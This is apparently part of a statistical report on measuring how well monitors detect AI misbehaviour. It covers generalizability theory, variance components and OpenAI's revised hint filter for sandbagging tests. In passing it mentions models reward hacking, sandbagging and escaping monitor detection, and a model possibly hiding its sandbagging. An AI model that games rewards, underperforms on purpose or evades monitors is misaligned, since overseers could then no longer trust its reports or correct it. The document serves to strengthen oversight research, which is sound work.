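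A more accurate monitor doesn't guarantee a higher ceiling, because it also leaves less room for models to differ. If every model scores between 0.90 and 1.00, the variation between models is small along with the rest of the variation, and the ceiling depends on the ratio of the two. Labels can also be wrong. If a language model supplies them, a monitor that shares that model's idea of misconduct will score well for that reason alone.

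The pairwise result is harder to transfer. A tester could show a monitor one honest run and one hack by the same model and ask which is the hack. This would remove differences in threshold, since the monitor would only have to pick the more suspicious run. If the monitor gives every run a suspicion score, its success rate on such pairs is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a standard measure of how well scores separate two groups. A deployed monitor, however, sees one run at a time and must decide whether to raise an alarm. Although a pairwise score would be a good measure of how much evidence the monitor finds in the text, it would be a poor measure of how many hacks the monitor would stop.

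A reliable score is easier to check for correctness when it comes from monitors than when it comes from judges of answer quality. Judges can agree closely with each other and still be wrong. On a set of news summaries that human experts had rated, Anand increased the reliability of the judges' scores from 0.711 to 0.959 by adding articles and judges, but agreement with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 and then levelled off. On most benchmarks for answer quality, an error shared by all the judges would go unnoticed, whereas in a monitorability suite, people could find a mistake shared by all the monitors by comparing their verdicts with trustworthy labels.

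Studies of this kind that use monitors should also guard against stored responses, as Anand did. The service that relayed requests to the judges stored earlier responses, and at first it returned stored text for 99.8% of the repeated judgments, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. The same fault in a monitorability study would make the noise appear to be zero and inflate the estimated interactions.

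### Whether to fix one standard monitor

Two laboratories testing the same model in the same environments would get similar scores if they used the same monitor, with the same prompt and the same view of each run. Emmons and colleagues published the full prompt for their legibility and coverage ratings, and any capable model can run it. Sharing a prompt helps, but laboratories could still run it on different models, and the two raters in the Emmons study ranked some models differently on coverage.

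A fixed monitor would also stop developers from choosing one that gives their model a better score. In a simulation based on ratings of political ideology, Messing estimated that a developer who tried ten configurations and reported the best would gain 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Differences between judges accounted for 73% of the variation that the developer could exploit.

Treating the monitor as fixed, like the task types, makes its interaction with the models part of what the score measures, which removes the ceiling. This is legitimate for a company that will use the same monitor in deployment, because if that monitor reads model B badly, B is harder for the company to oversee.

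The same ranking is weaker evidence that one model's reasoning is clearer than another's. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) analyzed grades that two people and seven language models gave to essays by students of Chinese. They treated the raters as random because they wanted conclusions that would hold for other raters, and the two types of writing task as fixed because every version of the exam would include both. A general claim about a model's reasoning likewise calls for treating monitors as random, even though the available monitors are few and come from a handful of developers.

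A standard monitor would also become outdated. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from monitors, agents that were more capable relative to the monitor escaped detection more often. The pattern was less clear when monitors could read the reasoning, but a monitor chosen in 2026 could easily struggle with the models of 2028. Those models would then score lower even if their reasoning were just as informative to a newer monitor. Replacing the monitor would solve that problem, but new scores would no longer be comparable with older ones. Developers who use scores from a well-known monitor to choose among versions of a model would also be optimising for that monitor, deliberately or not.

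It is probably best to use one fixed monitor to track changes over time and at least one other to check whether a ranking depends on the choice of monitor. The second should come from a different developer. Anand found that open-weight judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how they used the scale. A second copy of the same judge, accessed through another provider, added almost no independent information.

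Adding monitors takes fewer resources than adding environments, because monitors can be run on existing transcripts. A developer that keeps its transcripts can also run a new standard monitor on those from old models before retiring the previous monitor. If both monitors rank the old models in the same order with similar gaps, the developer can adjust for a constant difference and continue the series. If the order changes, no single adjustment will make the old and new scores comparable.

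## Filtering, small samples and few models

Some tests have very few cases left by the time anyone calculates a score, and running a second monitor on the old transcripts doesn't add any. Intervention tests discard the most cases. If adding a hint doesn't make a model more likely to give the hinted answer, the hint has no effect for a monitor to detect, so Guan and colleagues drop the problem.

Problems on which the hint has a very small effect are little better. If a hint accounts for only 1 in 21 of the hinted answers, a monitor needs to flag just 1 in 21 for full credit, which it could easily do by accident. Testers therefore want problems on which the hint clearly affects the answer, and they have to find them with a limited number of runs.

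### OpenAI's revised filter

Chance can make a hint look effective when it has no effect. If a model gives the hinted answer 30% of the time whether or not it sees the hint, and testers make 30 runs with the hint and 30 without, the observed difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 0.12. OpenAI's original rule kept every problem with an observed difference above zero, which would include nearly half of the problems on which the hint does nothing. Guan and colleagues simulated a dataset in which the intervention had a large effect on 10% of problems and none on the rest. In a set of 1,000 problems with that mix, the original rule would keep the 100 with a real effect and up to 450 with none.

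An obvious improvement is to keep a problem only if the observed difference is more than 1.96 times its standard error. This removes most of the spurious cases, but the problems that pass will tend to be ones where luck exaggerated the effect, a bias known as the winner's curse. If a hint really raises the share of hinted answers from 30% to 40%, and each problem is run 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, the observed difference has to exceed about 24 percentage points to pass. Roughly one such problem in eight will pass, each with an observed effect more than twice the real one.

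The exaggeration carries over into the score. On this problem, the hint actually accounts for a quarter of the hinted answers. By chance, a sample might show 8 hinted answers in 30 runs without the hint and 16 in 30 with it, which implies that the hint accounts for half. A monitor that correctly flagged a quarter of the answers would then lose credit for not flagging another quarter.

The revised filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026, uses different runs for choosing a problem and for scoring it:

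1. Split the 30 runs in each condition at random into groups of 18 and 12.
2. Compare the two groups of 18. Keep the problem only if the difference is more than 1.96 times its standard error.
3. Calculate g-mean2 from the two groups of 12, provided that the difference between them is also above zero.
4. Combine the scores of the surviving problems as before.

Chance variation in the second step no longer inflates the effect used for scoring. The filter also removes most of the spurious cases. About 20 of the 900 problems with no effect in the example above would pass the second step, and about half of those would fail the third.

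Some bias remains for weak effects, because requiring a positive difference in the third step also selects for high measurements. For the hint with a real effect of 0.10, the average measured effect among problems that pass both steps would be about 0.2, compared with 0.3 if the testers used all 30 runs for both purposes. Splitting the runs also makes it harder for a problem to qualify. With 18 runs with the hint, 18 without, and a starting rate of 30%, the observed difference has to exceed about 0.31, so a problem with a real effect of 0.30 has about an even chance of qualifying.

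OpenAI's Sandbagging score appeared to fall late in a training run, when the hint had almost stopped affecting the model. By then the model's wrong answers often weren't the ones the hint suggested, but enough problems still qualified under the original filter for OpenAI to report a score. The revised filter removes the apparent fall because fewer than 10% of problems qualify from about step 600 of training, and OpenAI doesn't report a score when the share is that low.

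There is no usable measurement after step 600, so the results don't show that monitorability held steady. If the model had also become better at hiding its sandbagging, this test could not have detected the change.

### A different set of problems for each model

The researchers who replicated the impossible coding tasks in 2026 also ran the hint test on three open models, the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. They resampled the runs 100 times and applied the filter each time, which shows how much a problem's eligibility depends on chance.

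| Dataset | Model | Eligible on average | Always eligible | Sometimes eligible | Never eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (90 problems) | 7B | 20% | 9 | 27 | 54 |
| AIME | 14B | 19% | 7 | 21 | 62 |
| AIME | 32B | 24% | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| GPQA (445 problems) | 7B | 17% | 24 | 169 | 252 |
| GPQA | 14B | 16% | 31 | 126 | 288 |
| GPQA | 32B | 16% | 26 | 130 | 289 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 7B | 5% | 2 | 61 | 437 |
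| MATH | 14B | 3% | 4 | 35 | 461 |
| MATH | 32B | 3% | 6 | 33 | 461 |

None of the three models would receive a score on MATH under OpenAI's 10% rule. On AIME, each model's score would be based on about 17 to 22 problems. More problems qualify on GPQA, but the set changes from draw to draw. For the 7B model, 169 problems qualify in some draws and only 24 qualify in all of them.

The eligible problems also differ between models. If a problem's eligibility for the 7B model were unrelated to its eligibility for the 14B model, the models would typically share only three or four of the 90 AIME problems. The real overlap is probably larger, because some hints are more persuasive than others, but it would average at most about 17.

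After filtering, each model is scored on its own set of problems (in generalizability theory, problems are nested within models rather than crossed with them), so differences in difficulty no longer cancel out of the ranking. The selection also isn't random. A strong mathematician may follow a hint only on problems it can't solve, while a weaker one also follows hints on easier problems. The monitor would then read reasoning about hard problems from the first model and about a mix of hard and easier problems from the second.

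Testers could compare the models only on problems that qualify for both, but this would leave few problems and would leave out those where the hint influences only one model. A stronger hint would make more problems qualify, though a hint that works well on one model may barely affect another.

### Small-sample error in g-mean2

Environments that label each run individually also have too few positive cases when models rarely misbehave. The standard error of a true positive rate is √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of positive cases). The table below assumes a true positive rate of 0.80, a true negative rate of 0.90, and enough honest runs to measure the true negative rate almost exactly.

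| Positive cases | Standard error of the true positive rate | Standard error of g-mean2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With three cases, the minimum OpenAI accepts, the standard error is four times model A's 0.05 lead over model B. The distribution of errors is also far from a bell curve. A monitor with an actual true positive rate of 0.80 would catch all three cases 51% of the time, two of them 38% of the time, and one or none 10% of the time. Its measured g-mean2 would therefore usually be 0.90 or 0.60, when the true value is 0.72.

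The formula for the standard error fails when the monitor catches every case, because the observed rate is then 1.00 and the formula gives an error of zero. An analyst who gave more weight to scores with smaller errors would trust this score most, even if it came from only three cases. A monitor with a real rate of 0.29 would catch all three about one time in forty.

Intervention tests can have samples just as small within each problem. After the revised filter splits the runs, 12 runs with the hint remain for scoring. If the model gives the hinted answer in 60% of them, the true positive rate for that problem is calculated from about seven answers. Averaging over many problems reduces this noise, but AIME provides only about 20 problems to average.

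Even with plenty of cases, different pairs of true positive and true negative rates can give the same g-mean2. For example, a monitor scores 0.81 if both rates are 0.90, or if the true positive rate is 0.81 and the true negative rate is 1.00. Suppose 10 of a developer's 10,000 runs involve misconduct. With the first pair of rates, the monitor would catch 9 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. With the second, it would catch about 8 and raise none. If these rates came from two models, comparing g-mean2 would show no difference between the models.

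The same cancellation can affect variance components. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so

variance of log(g-mean2) = variance of log(TPR) + variance of log(TNR) + 2 × covariance

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. If models differ mainly in how readily their style triggers the monitor, those with high true positive rates will have low true negative rates. The covariance is then negative, and g-mean2 varies less between models than the separate rates would suggest. Analysts should therefore estimate components for each rate as well as for the score. Separate analyses also let them account for the number of cases behind each rate, which might be 10 for one and 990 for the other.

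### Estimating components from an incomplete table

Filters and minimum counts leave gaps in the table of scores. In the invented example, losing model A's score in environment 4 raised A's lead over B from 0.05 to 0.15. An equation with one effect for each model and one for each environment would predict 0.60 for the missing score, which reduces the lead only to 0.10. A's real score was 0.40, which is unusually low and can't be inferred from the other scores.

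Analysts have three main ways to estimate the components themselves.

Analysis of variance, which the invented example uses, sets each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solves for the variance components. The textbook chapter *Reliability* describes it as the least computationally demanding of the methods it covers "but also the bluntest", since it uses only a few summaries of the data. When cells are missing, the simple formulas no longer hold, and different ways of adjusting them can give different answers. The method can also produce a negative variance estimate, which analysts usually replace with zero.

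Restricted maximum likelihood finds the variance components that make the observed scores most probable, allowing for the overall average being estimated from the same data. It uses every available score, even if the table is incomplete. But it normally gives one best estimate for each component, and with sparse data that estimate is often exactly zero. A reader could mistake a zero for proof that models don't differ, when the data are too sparse to show a difference.

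Bayesian multilevel analysis starts from a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before the data are seen, and produces a range of values with their probabilities. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present an AISI framework for applying this analysis to evaluations with layers, such as repeated runs within questions and questions within subject areas. They argue that it gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. It does this through partial pooling, which uses data from similar groups to improve the estimate for a group with little data.

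Suppose that true positive rates average 0.80 across environments, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that the monitor catches three out of three cases in a new environment. Partial pooling would lower the estimated rate there from 1.00 to about 0.83. If the monitor caught 100 out of 100, the estimate would be about 0.97, because 100 cases are much stronger evidence than three.

Partial pooling works badly if the new environment is unlike the others. It would make an environment with three cases and unusually open reasoning look ordinary. The prior also matters more when data are scarce, which is when analysts most want to use one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for small evaluations, uses conventional methods instead. It acknowledges that Bayesian methods have advantages in small studies and calls a Bayesian version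 an exciting direction for future work.

For monitorability, the Bayesian approach is probably the best of the three, mainly because it shows the uncertainty. It can also give a developer the probability that a model's average exceeds, say, 0.60. Luettgau and colleagues recommend such probabilities for safety thresholds, since a model just below a threshold may be no safer than one just above it.

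However, no method can make up for a lack of overlap in how models were tested. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* analyses 29,923 runs from a leaderboard on which only 9 of 54 models took all nine benchmarks. Those nine models, and software shared between benchmarks, link scores that could not otherwise be compared. If OpenAI tested its models only in its unreleased environments and an outside laboratory used only the public ones, a Bayesian program would still produce estimates, but the comparison between the two groups of models would come from the prior rather than the data.

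Missing monitorability scores depend on the models' behaviour, since a model has no score in environments where it seldom misbehaves or where it ignores the hint. The standard versions of restricted maximum likelihood and Bayesian analysis assume that, given the observed scores, the missing ones follow the same pattern. If a model tends to misbehave less often in environments where its misbehaviour would be hard to see, both methods will make it look easier to monitor than it is.

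### Probabilities and log-odds

Two analysts with the same data can also report different variance shares because they used different scales. One may use probabilities, such as a true positive rate of 0.80, while the other uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of success to the probability of failure. A rate of 0.80 corresponds to log-odds of log(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39.

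| | Model A | Model B | Gap in probability | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| Environment 2 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.4 |

Model A's advantage is three times as large in environment 1 as in the other environment when measured in probabilities, so the analysis shows an interaction between model and environment. The interaction almost disappears in log-odds, where the advantage is about the same in both environments, because log-odds stretch out differences near 0 and 1, where probabilities have little room to vary.

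The scales also handle the randomness of a single run differently. When each observation is a success or a failure, an analysis of probabilities includes that randomness in the residual, which can easily become the largest component. An analysis of log-odds sets it at a fixed variance of π²/3 (about 3.29) and compares the other components with that value.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* fitted the same capability data in several ways. Its results illustrate the problem, but the percentages can't be carried over to monitorability. For the whole leaderboard, the residual made up 46% of the variation on the probability scale using restricted maximum likelihood, and 24% on the log-odds scale using a similar method. Models accounted for about 3% in both. Results for a single benchmark were much less stable. The table gives the results for SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 programming tasks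 that 24 models attempted with two scaffolds.

| Method | Scale | Share due to models | Share due to scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted maximum likelihood | Probability | 6% | 25% |
| Bayesian | Probability | 3% | 65% |
| Maximum likelihood | Log-odds | 27% | 10% |
| Bayesian | Log-odds | 14% | 26% |

According to the study, the probability scale understates the shares due to named sources when results are simply pass or fail. That is right if the goal is to describe an underlying ability. But a developer who reports average g-mean2 needs to know how dependable that average is, and it is on the probability scale. Log-odds suit the true positive and true negative rates better, because each is the number of successes out of a known number of cases. The scale also matters for Messing's figures on disagreement between judges, because his data were yes-or-no verdicts and 94% of them were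 the same.

*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, summarises a guide to log-odds models of this kind. The agency applied them to results from 22 language models on three capability benchmarks and found that they often measured uncertainty more precisely than simpler methods, though they required more assumptions. It also used them to separate variation between repeated attempts at the same question from variation between questions. The language models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logical fallacies, but their results on the table questions varied less between attempts and more between questions.

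### Why a few models are not enough

Testers can make thousands of runs and still know little about how much models differ, because each model provides only one value of the model effect. The table gives the 95% range for the true variance between models, as a multiple of the estimate. The calculation assumes that the testers measured every model's average perfectly and that the models are independent draws from a bell curve.

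| Number of models | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 39.5 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8.3 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 2.9 |
| 54 | 0.71 | 1.5 |

Measurement error widens these ranges further. In the invented example with three models, the generalizability coefficient was 0.43, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.99. With twelve models and the same mean squares, the interval would still run from 0 to about 0.8. A coefficient from a handful of models is therefore almost useless without an interval.

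In the *Agent Evaluation Reliability* leaderboard, the estimated standard deviation on the log-odds scale was almost the same for the 54 models (0.78) as for the 13 scaffolds (0.79). The 95% interval was much wider for scaffolds (0.06 to 1.74) than for models (0.52 to 1.07). The small number of scaffolds made their effect harder to isolate, as did the fact that most appeared on only one benchmark.

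Adding old or weak models is an easy way to enlarge a sample, but the wider range can raise the coefficient, as with the ceiling calculated from Young's twelve models, without making the test better at separating two similar new models.

### Models from the same family

The calculations so far treat models as independent draws, which they often aren't. A developer may build several models from the same base, train them on similar data or use one to produce training material for the next. The three models in the hint replication, for example, are all Qwen models trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, so their similar eligibility rates on GPQA are weak evidence about other models.

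In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on six capability benchmarks. Many were fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. The researchers call this pseudo-replication and warn that it makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases them towards the most common model families.

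In the same study, differences between benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variation in benchmark scores, the contributor who submitted a model for about 9%, the model's architecture for 4%, and the way it had been tuned or prepared for use for 2%. The contributor's share includes unrecorded differences in training and documentation, so it doesn't measure personal skill alone. These percentages come from capability scores and may be quite different for monitorability. But they suggest that who made a model can matter more than its architecture, and training choices that one developer applies to all its models could easily affect how those models write their reasoning.

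Suppose testers have twelve models, four from each of three developers, and the universe scores of any two models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5. An estimate of the variance between models would be about as uncertain as one from seven independent models. It would also be about 14% too low on average, because models from the same developer resemble each other.

Analysts can deal with this by splitting the model effect in two:

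ν(m) = ν(f) + ν(m:f)

Here ν(f) is the effect of the family, and ν(m:f) is the difference between a model and the rest of its family. When OpenAI compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the family effect cancels out, leaving only the differences within the family. If those differences account for 0.0010 of the invented model component of 0.0025, the coefficient over four environments drops from 0.43 to 0.23. The real drop may be smaller, because related models probably also share strengths and weaknesses in particular environments, which would reduce the interaction.

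Estimating the family effect requires several families, and a suite with models from three developers has only three. Counting reasoning-effort settings as separate models adds to the problem. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* does this, so some of its 54 models are very closely related. When the study removed one model at a time, the share of variation due to models stayed between 2.8% and 3.6%. That test can't detect dependence within families, because the rest of the removed model's family stays in the data. Removing all of one developer's models at a time would be a better check.

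## How many environments a dependable comparison needs

Once testers have even rough estimates of the variance components, they can work out how reliable a larger test would be before they build it. They keep the estimated components, change the number of environments or monitors in the formula, and recalculate the error. Measurement specialists call this a decision study.

The twelve invented scores gave components of 0.0025 for models, 0.0200 for environments and 0.0133 for the interaction with the residual. With four environments, the generalizability coefficient was 0.43. Suppose that the testers want 0.80. The error variance can then be at most a quarter of the model component, or 0.000625. For ranking models that all took the same environments, the error is 0.0133 divided by the number of environments, so the testers need

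0.0133 / 0.000625 = 21.3

or, in practice, 22 environments. If they want to compare scores with a fixed threshold, the difficulty of the environments also counts as error. A dependability index of 0.80 then requires

(0.0200 + 0.0133) / 0.000625 = 53.3

or 54 environments.

| Environments | Coefficient for ranking | Dependability index | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
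| 10 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 22 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| 41 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 54 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 84 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.03 |

OpenAI's suite has 24 environments. If its variance components were like those in the invented example, 24 environments would be just enough to rank models with a coefficient of 0.80, but far too few for dependable absolute scores.

The required number also depends on which models the testers compare. Suppose the models typically differ from their average by 0.025 instead of 0.05, as successive versions from one developer might. Halving the spread divides the model component by four, so ranking the models then takes 86 environments, even though the environments are no worse. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* likewise reports that leaderboards become less reliable when the leading models are close together, regardless of the benchmark's quality.

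Uncertainty in the underlying estimates also makes a projection uncertain. The October 2026 version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports a coefficient of 0.251 for six models on four safety benchmarks, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. If all the error came from the choice of benchmarks, reaching a coefficient of 0.80 would take 48 benchmarks at the central estimate and three at the upper limit. At the lower limit, no number would be enough.

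The lower limit is possible in some tests. *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026), a study of how students reason about online sources, projected that four tasks per student would give a coefficient of 0.70 on two of its measures, and that a third measure would need about 22 tasks. But the study could not establish that students differed consistently on the third measure. If they don't, averaging over more tasks can't produce a reliable ranking.

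### Why 0.80

The 0.80 target is a convention that researchers often trace to Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory*. In the 1978 edition, Nunnally accepted 0.70 for early-stage research and saw little point in going far beyond 0.80 in basic research, but wanted at least 0.90 for important decisions about individual people. Deciding whether to rely on monitoring for a particular model seems closer to those decisions than to basic research.

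Work on AI systems uses several reliability targets. *Ask Which, Not How Good* calls 0.80 conventional, the textbook chapter *Reliability* uses 0.90 as its example, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* illustrates its cost calculations with about 0.71. A higher target requires many more environments. With the invented components, ranking takes 13 environments for 0.70, 22 for 0.80 and 48 for 0.90.

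If models' universe scores and errors are both normally distributed, a test with a coefficient of 0.80 puts about 85% of randomly chosen pairs of models in the right order. Most mistakes involve models with similar scores, which are often the ones a developer most wants to compare.

Even with a much higher coefficient, the top of a ranking can remain uncertain. *FlavourBench* (2026), a capability benchmark about cooking, has a coefficient of 0.936 with 534 tasks. Its developers repeatedly drew about half of the tasks at random and ranked the models again. The new rankings typically correlated at 0.952 with the full ranking, but the same model came first in only 46.1% of the draws.

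### The smallest gap a test can detect

A developer who wants to know whether model A is really easier to monitor than model B can ask for the minimum detectable difference instead. Each model's average has its own error, so the variance of the error in the gap between two models is twice as large. At 95% confidence,

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

With 22 environments, the minimum detectable difference is 0.068, so a test that meets the 0.80 target would be too small to establish A's 0.05 lead. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would require 41 environments.

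Even with 41 environments, the test would have only a 50% chance of detecting a real gap of 0.05, because the measured gap would be smaller than 0.05 about half the time. For an 80% chance, known as 80% power, testers replace 1.96 in the formula with 2.80, which raises the requirement to 84 environments.

The minimum detectable difference is often more useful than the coefficient because it is in the same units as the score and doesn't depend on how far apart the other models in the test are. Brennan similarly argues that an examiner might accept a fairly low coefficient on the Californian science assessment if the test measured each student accurately. With one rater and marks from 0 to 4, three tasks would give a 95% interval two points wide, and twelve would narrow it to one point.

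Testers can also estimate the minimum detectable difference more precisely, because its formula doesn't include the variance between models. With eight models and twelve environments, the mean square for models has 7 degrees of freedom and a standard error of roughly 53% of its value. The residual mean square has 77 degrees of freedom and a standard error of roughly 16% of its value. The minimum detectable difference depends on the square root of the residual mean square, which halves the relative error to about 8%. In Anand's data on judges of answer quality, the uncertainty in the minimum detectable difference was about 7% either way, compared with more than 100% for the variance between systems.

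Anand also compared these limits with 60 improvements taken from published papers. With 30 questions, one judge and one run, the minimum detectable difference ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while the median published improvement was 0.28. These limits apply to benchmarks scored by judges, but developers could make the same comparison for any monitorability gap they publish.

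The formula uses an average over all the models, but a particular pair may be easier or harder to separate. For example, the gap between two models from the same developer probably varies less between environments. In the invented scores, A's lead over B was 0.10, −0.10, 0.20 and zero in the four environments. The variance of those leads is 0.0167, compared with an average of 0.0267 for all pairs. Using the lower figure reduces the requirement from 41 environments to 26, but four differences are far too few to rely on that figure.

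### Adding task types and monitors

These calculations treat the environments as one pool and use a single monitor. For a suite with *T* task types, *E* environments in each type and *J* monitors, the error in a ranking is

σ²(mt)/T + σ²(me:t)/(T × E) + σ²(mj)/J + σ²(mtj)/(T × J) + σ²(residual)/(T × E × J)

The coefficient is the model component divided by the sum of the model component and this error. Each component of the error shrinks only when the testers add more of the conditions named in it. For absolute scores, the error also includes differences in difficulty between types, environments and monitors, and the interactions among those conditions.

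When several monitors read the same transcripts, the residual should include only variation specific to one monitor's reading. If model A had a lucky batch of runs, its score rises under every monitor, so averaging over monitors won't remove that noise. It belongs in the interaction between model and environment.

Suppose that a larger pilot gives these invented components, and that the three-way interaction among model, type and monitor is zero:

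| Source | Component | Error with three types of eight environments and one monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.0025 | not an error |
| Model × type | 0.0020 | 0.00067 |
| Model × environment | 0.0060 | 0.00025 |
| Model × monitor | 0.0005 | 0.00050 |
| Residual | 0.0050 | 0.00021 |

The interaction between model and monitor is the smallest component but the second-largest source of error, because the suite has 24 environments and only one monitor. The errors add up to about 0.0016, which gives a coefficient of 0.61. The table below shows the coefficients that other designs would give.

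| Design | Coefficient | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 24 environments in three types, one monitor | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Unlimited environments in three types, one monitor | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| 24 environments in three types, three monitors | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| 24 environments in six types, one monitor | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| 24 environments in three fixed types, one monitor | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| 24 environments in three fixed types, three monitors | 0.87 | 0.06 |

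Having two more monitors read the existing transcripts would improve the ranking as much as building unlimited environments. If the types are a random sample, neither change would raise the coefficient to 0.80, because with three types it can't exceed 0.79 even with unlimited environments and monitors.

Treating the three environment types as fixed raises the coefficient from 0.61 to 0.77 without any new data, but the result then applies only to those types. With one monitor, the testers still couldn't detect a gap of 0.05 that would hold for other monitors, because the interaction between model and monitor alone keeps the minimum detectable difference above 0.06. With three monitors and fixed types, 17 environments of each type would be enough to detect that gap.

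### Breadth and depth in agent benchmarks

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* applies almost the same formula to capability benchmarks for agents, with benchmarks in place of task types, tasks in place of environments, and scaffolds in place of monitors. It uses 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from the Harbor Index, a collection of difficult agent tasks. Its figures serve here only to illustrate what happens when testers add more of a condition that isn't the main source of error.

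For each of the nine leaderboard benchmarks, the researchers calculated how reliably it ranks complete systems (a model together with its scaffold) and how reliably it ranks the underlying models. They then projected how reliably each benchmark would rank models if it had unlimited tasks of the same kind. The table shows five of the nine.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
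|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Across all nine, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. A company choosing a complete system to buy could trust these rankings, but someone comparing only the models often could not. This is similar to the difference between ranking models for a single monitor and ranking them for monitors in general.

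The largest gain from unlimited tasks would be 0.097, on τ-bench Airline. Adding to Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks would hardly help, because the ranking of models depends heavily on the scaffold. The estimated agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of the same models on the same tasks was 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard. These figures are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

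Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks helped much more. The projected reliability for models rose from about 0.44 with a single benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. The study's published estimates show why. On the log-odds scale, the variance components are about 0.608 for models, 0.270 for model × benchmark, 0.130 for model × scaffold and 0.303 for the three-way interaction. With one scaffold and so many tasks that their error is negligible, the coefficients are

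one benchmark: 0.608 / (0.608 + 0.270 + 0.130 + 0.303) = 0.46

nine benchmarks: 0.608 / (0.608 + 0.270/9 + 0.130 + 0.303/9) = 0.76

Adding benchmarks reduces two of the three errors, but adding tasks to one benchmark reduces none. For the same reason, it is better to use many environments with a moderate number of runs than a few environments with a very large number, as long as each environment still has enough positive cases for a usable score.

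Using fewer tasks from each of several benchmarks can also save money. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000. The researchers estimate that a balanced selection of tasks would be about as reliable for $19,000, and that 14 tasks per benchmark would reach a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, a saving of 83%. When they checked the general pattern with small random sets of tasks, rankings based on 15 tasks per benchmark had an average correlation of 0.932 with the ranking from all the tasks.

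These savings assume that the benchmarks already exist, since the study's argument for breadth at a fixed task budget explicitly leaves out the cost of setting up a new one. That cost could be large for monitorability, because each new environment needs its own problems, tools and a way to establish the true label. If an existing environment's scores are still noisy, a developer might reasonably add runs there first.

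Removing CORE-Bench Hard reduced the reliability of the pooled ranking more than removing any other benchmark, because that benchmark separated the models unusually well. A new monitorability environment would add little to a ranking if every model scored close to 1.00 in it.

### Why near-copies count for less

Near-copies of an environment don't offset one another in an average the way different environments do. If model A explains its shortcuts openly in one impossible coding task, it will probably do so in a version with slightly different instructions. If the interaction effects in *k* similar environments have a correlation of *r*, the environments are worth only

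k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. Five versions of one environment with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2.

Suppose testers start with four environments and make four variants of each, which gives 20 environments including the originals. With the first set of invented components, and with the whole residual treated as interaction, the usual formula gives a coefficient of 0.79. If the variants correlate at 0.8, the 20 environments provide less information than five independent ones would, and the real coefficient is 0.47.

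The mistake is harder to spot if the pilot contains only variants of a single environment. Any advantage or disadvantage a model has across those variants then looks like a lasting difference between models. With four variants and the same correlation of 0.8, the analysis would give a coefficient of 0.95, although the coefficient for the wider range of environments would be only 0.18. The 0.95 would be correct for a claim about that one kind of environment. Brennan warns examiners that making each task a slight modification of the others can raise reliability but limits how well the score generalizes to other kinds of performance.

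OpenAI's 24 environments belong to 13 evaluations, and environments in the same evaluation may be similar. With the first set of invented components, 24 independent environments would give a coefficient of 0.82 and 13 would give 0.71. If environments in the same evaluation were partly redundant, the coefficient would be between these values. A developer could test for this redundancy by checking whether models' residuals are positively correlated across environments from the same evaluation.

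### The precedent from performance tests

Educational researchers faced the same problem in the early 1990s, when several American states began to replace multiple-choice questions with practical tasks. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, found that the choice of tasks was a much larger problem than disagreement between raters, which had worried many people. They analysed three school assessments and two military ones, and projected how many tasks each would need to reach a coefficient of about 0.80 with one rater.

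| Assessment | People tested | Share of variation due to person × task | Tasks for about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science investigations | 50 | 82% | 23 |
| Mathematics | 105 | 49% | 15 |
| Californian science assessment | 120 | 48% | 8 |
| Navy machinists | 26 | 60% | 17 |
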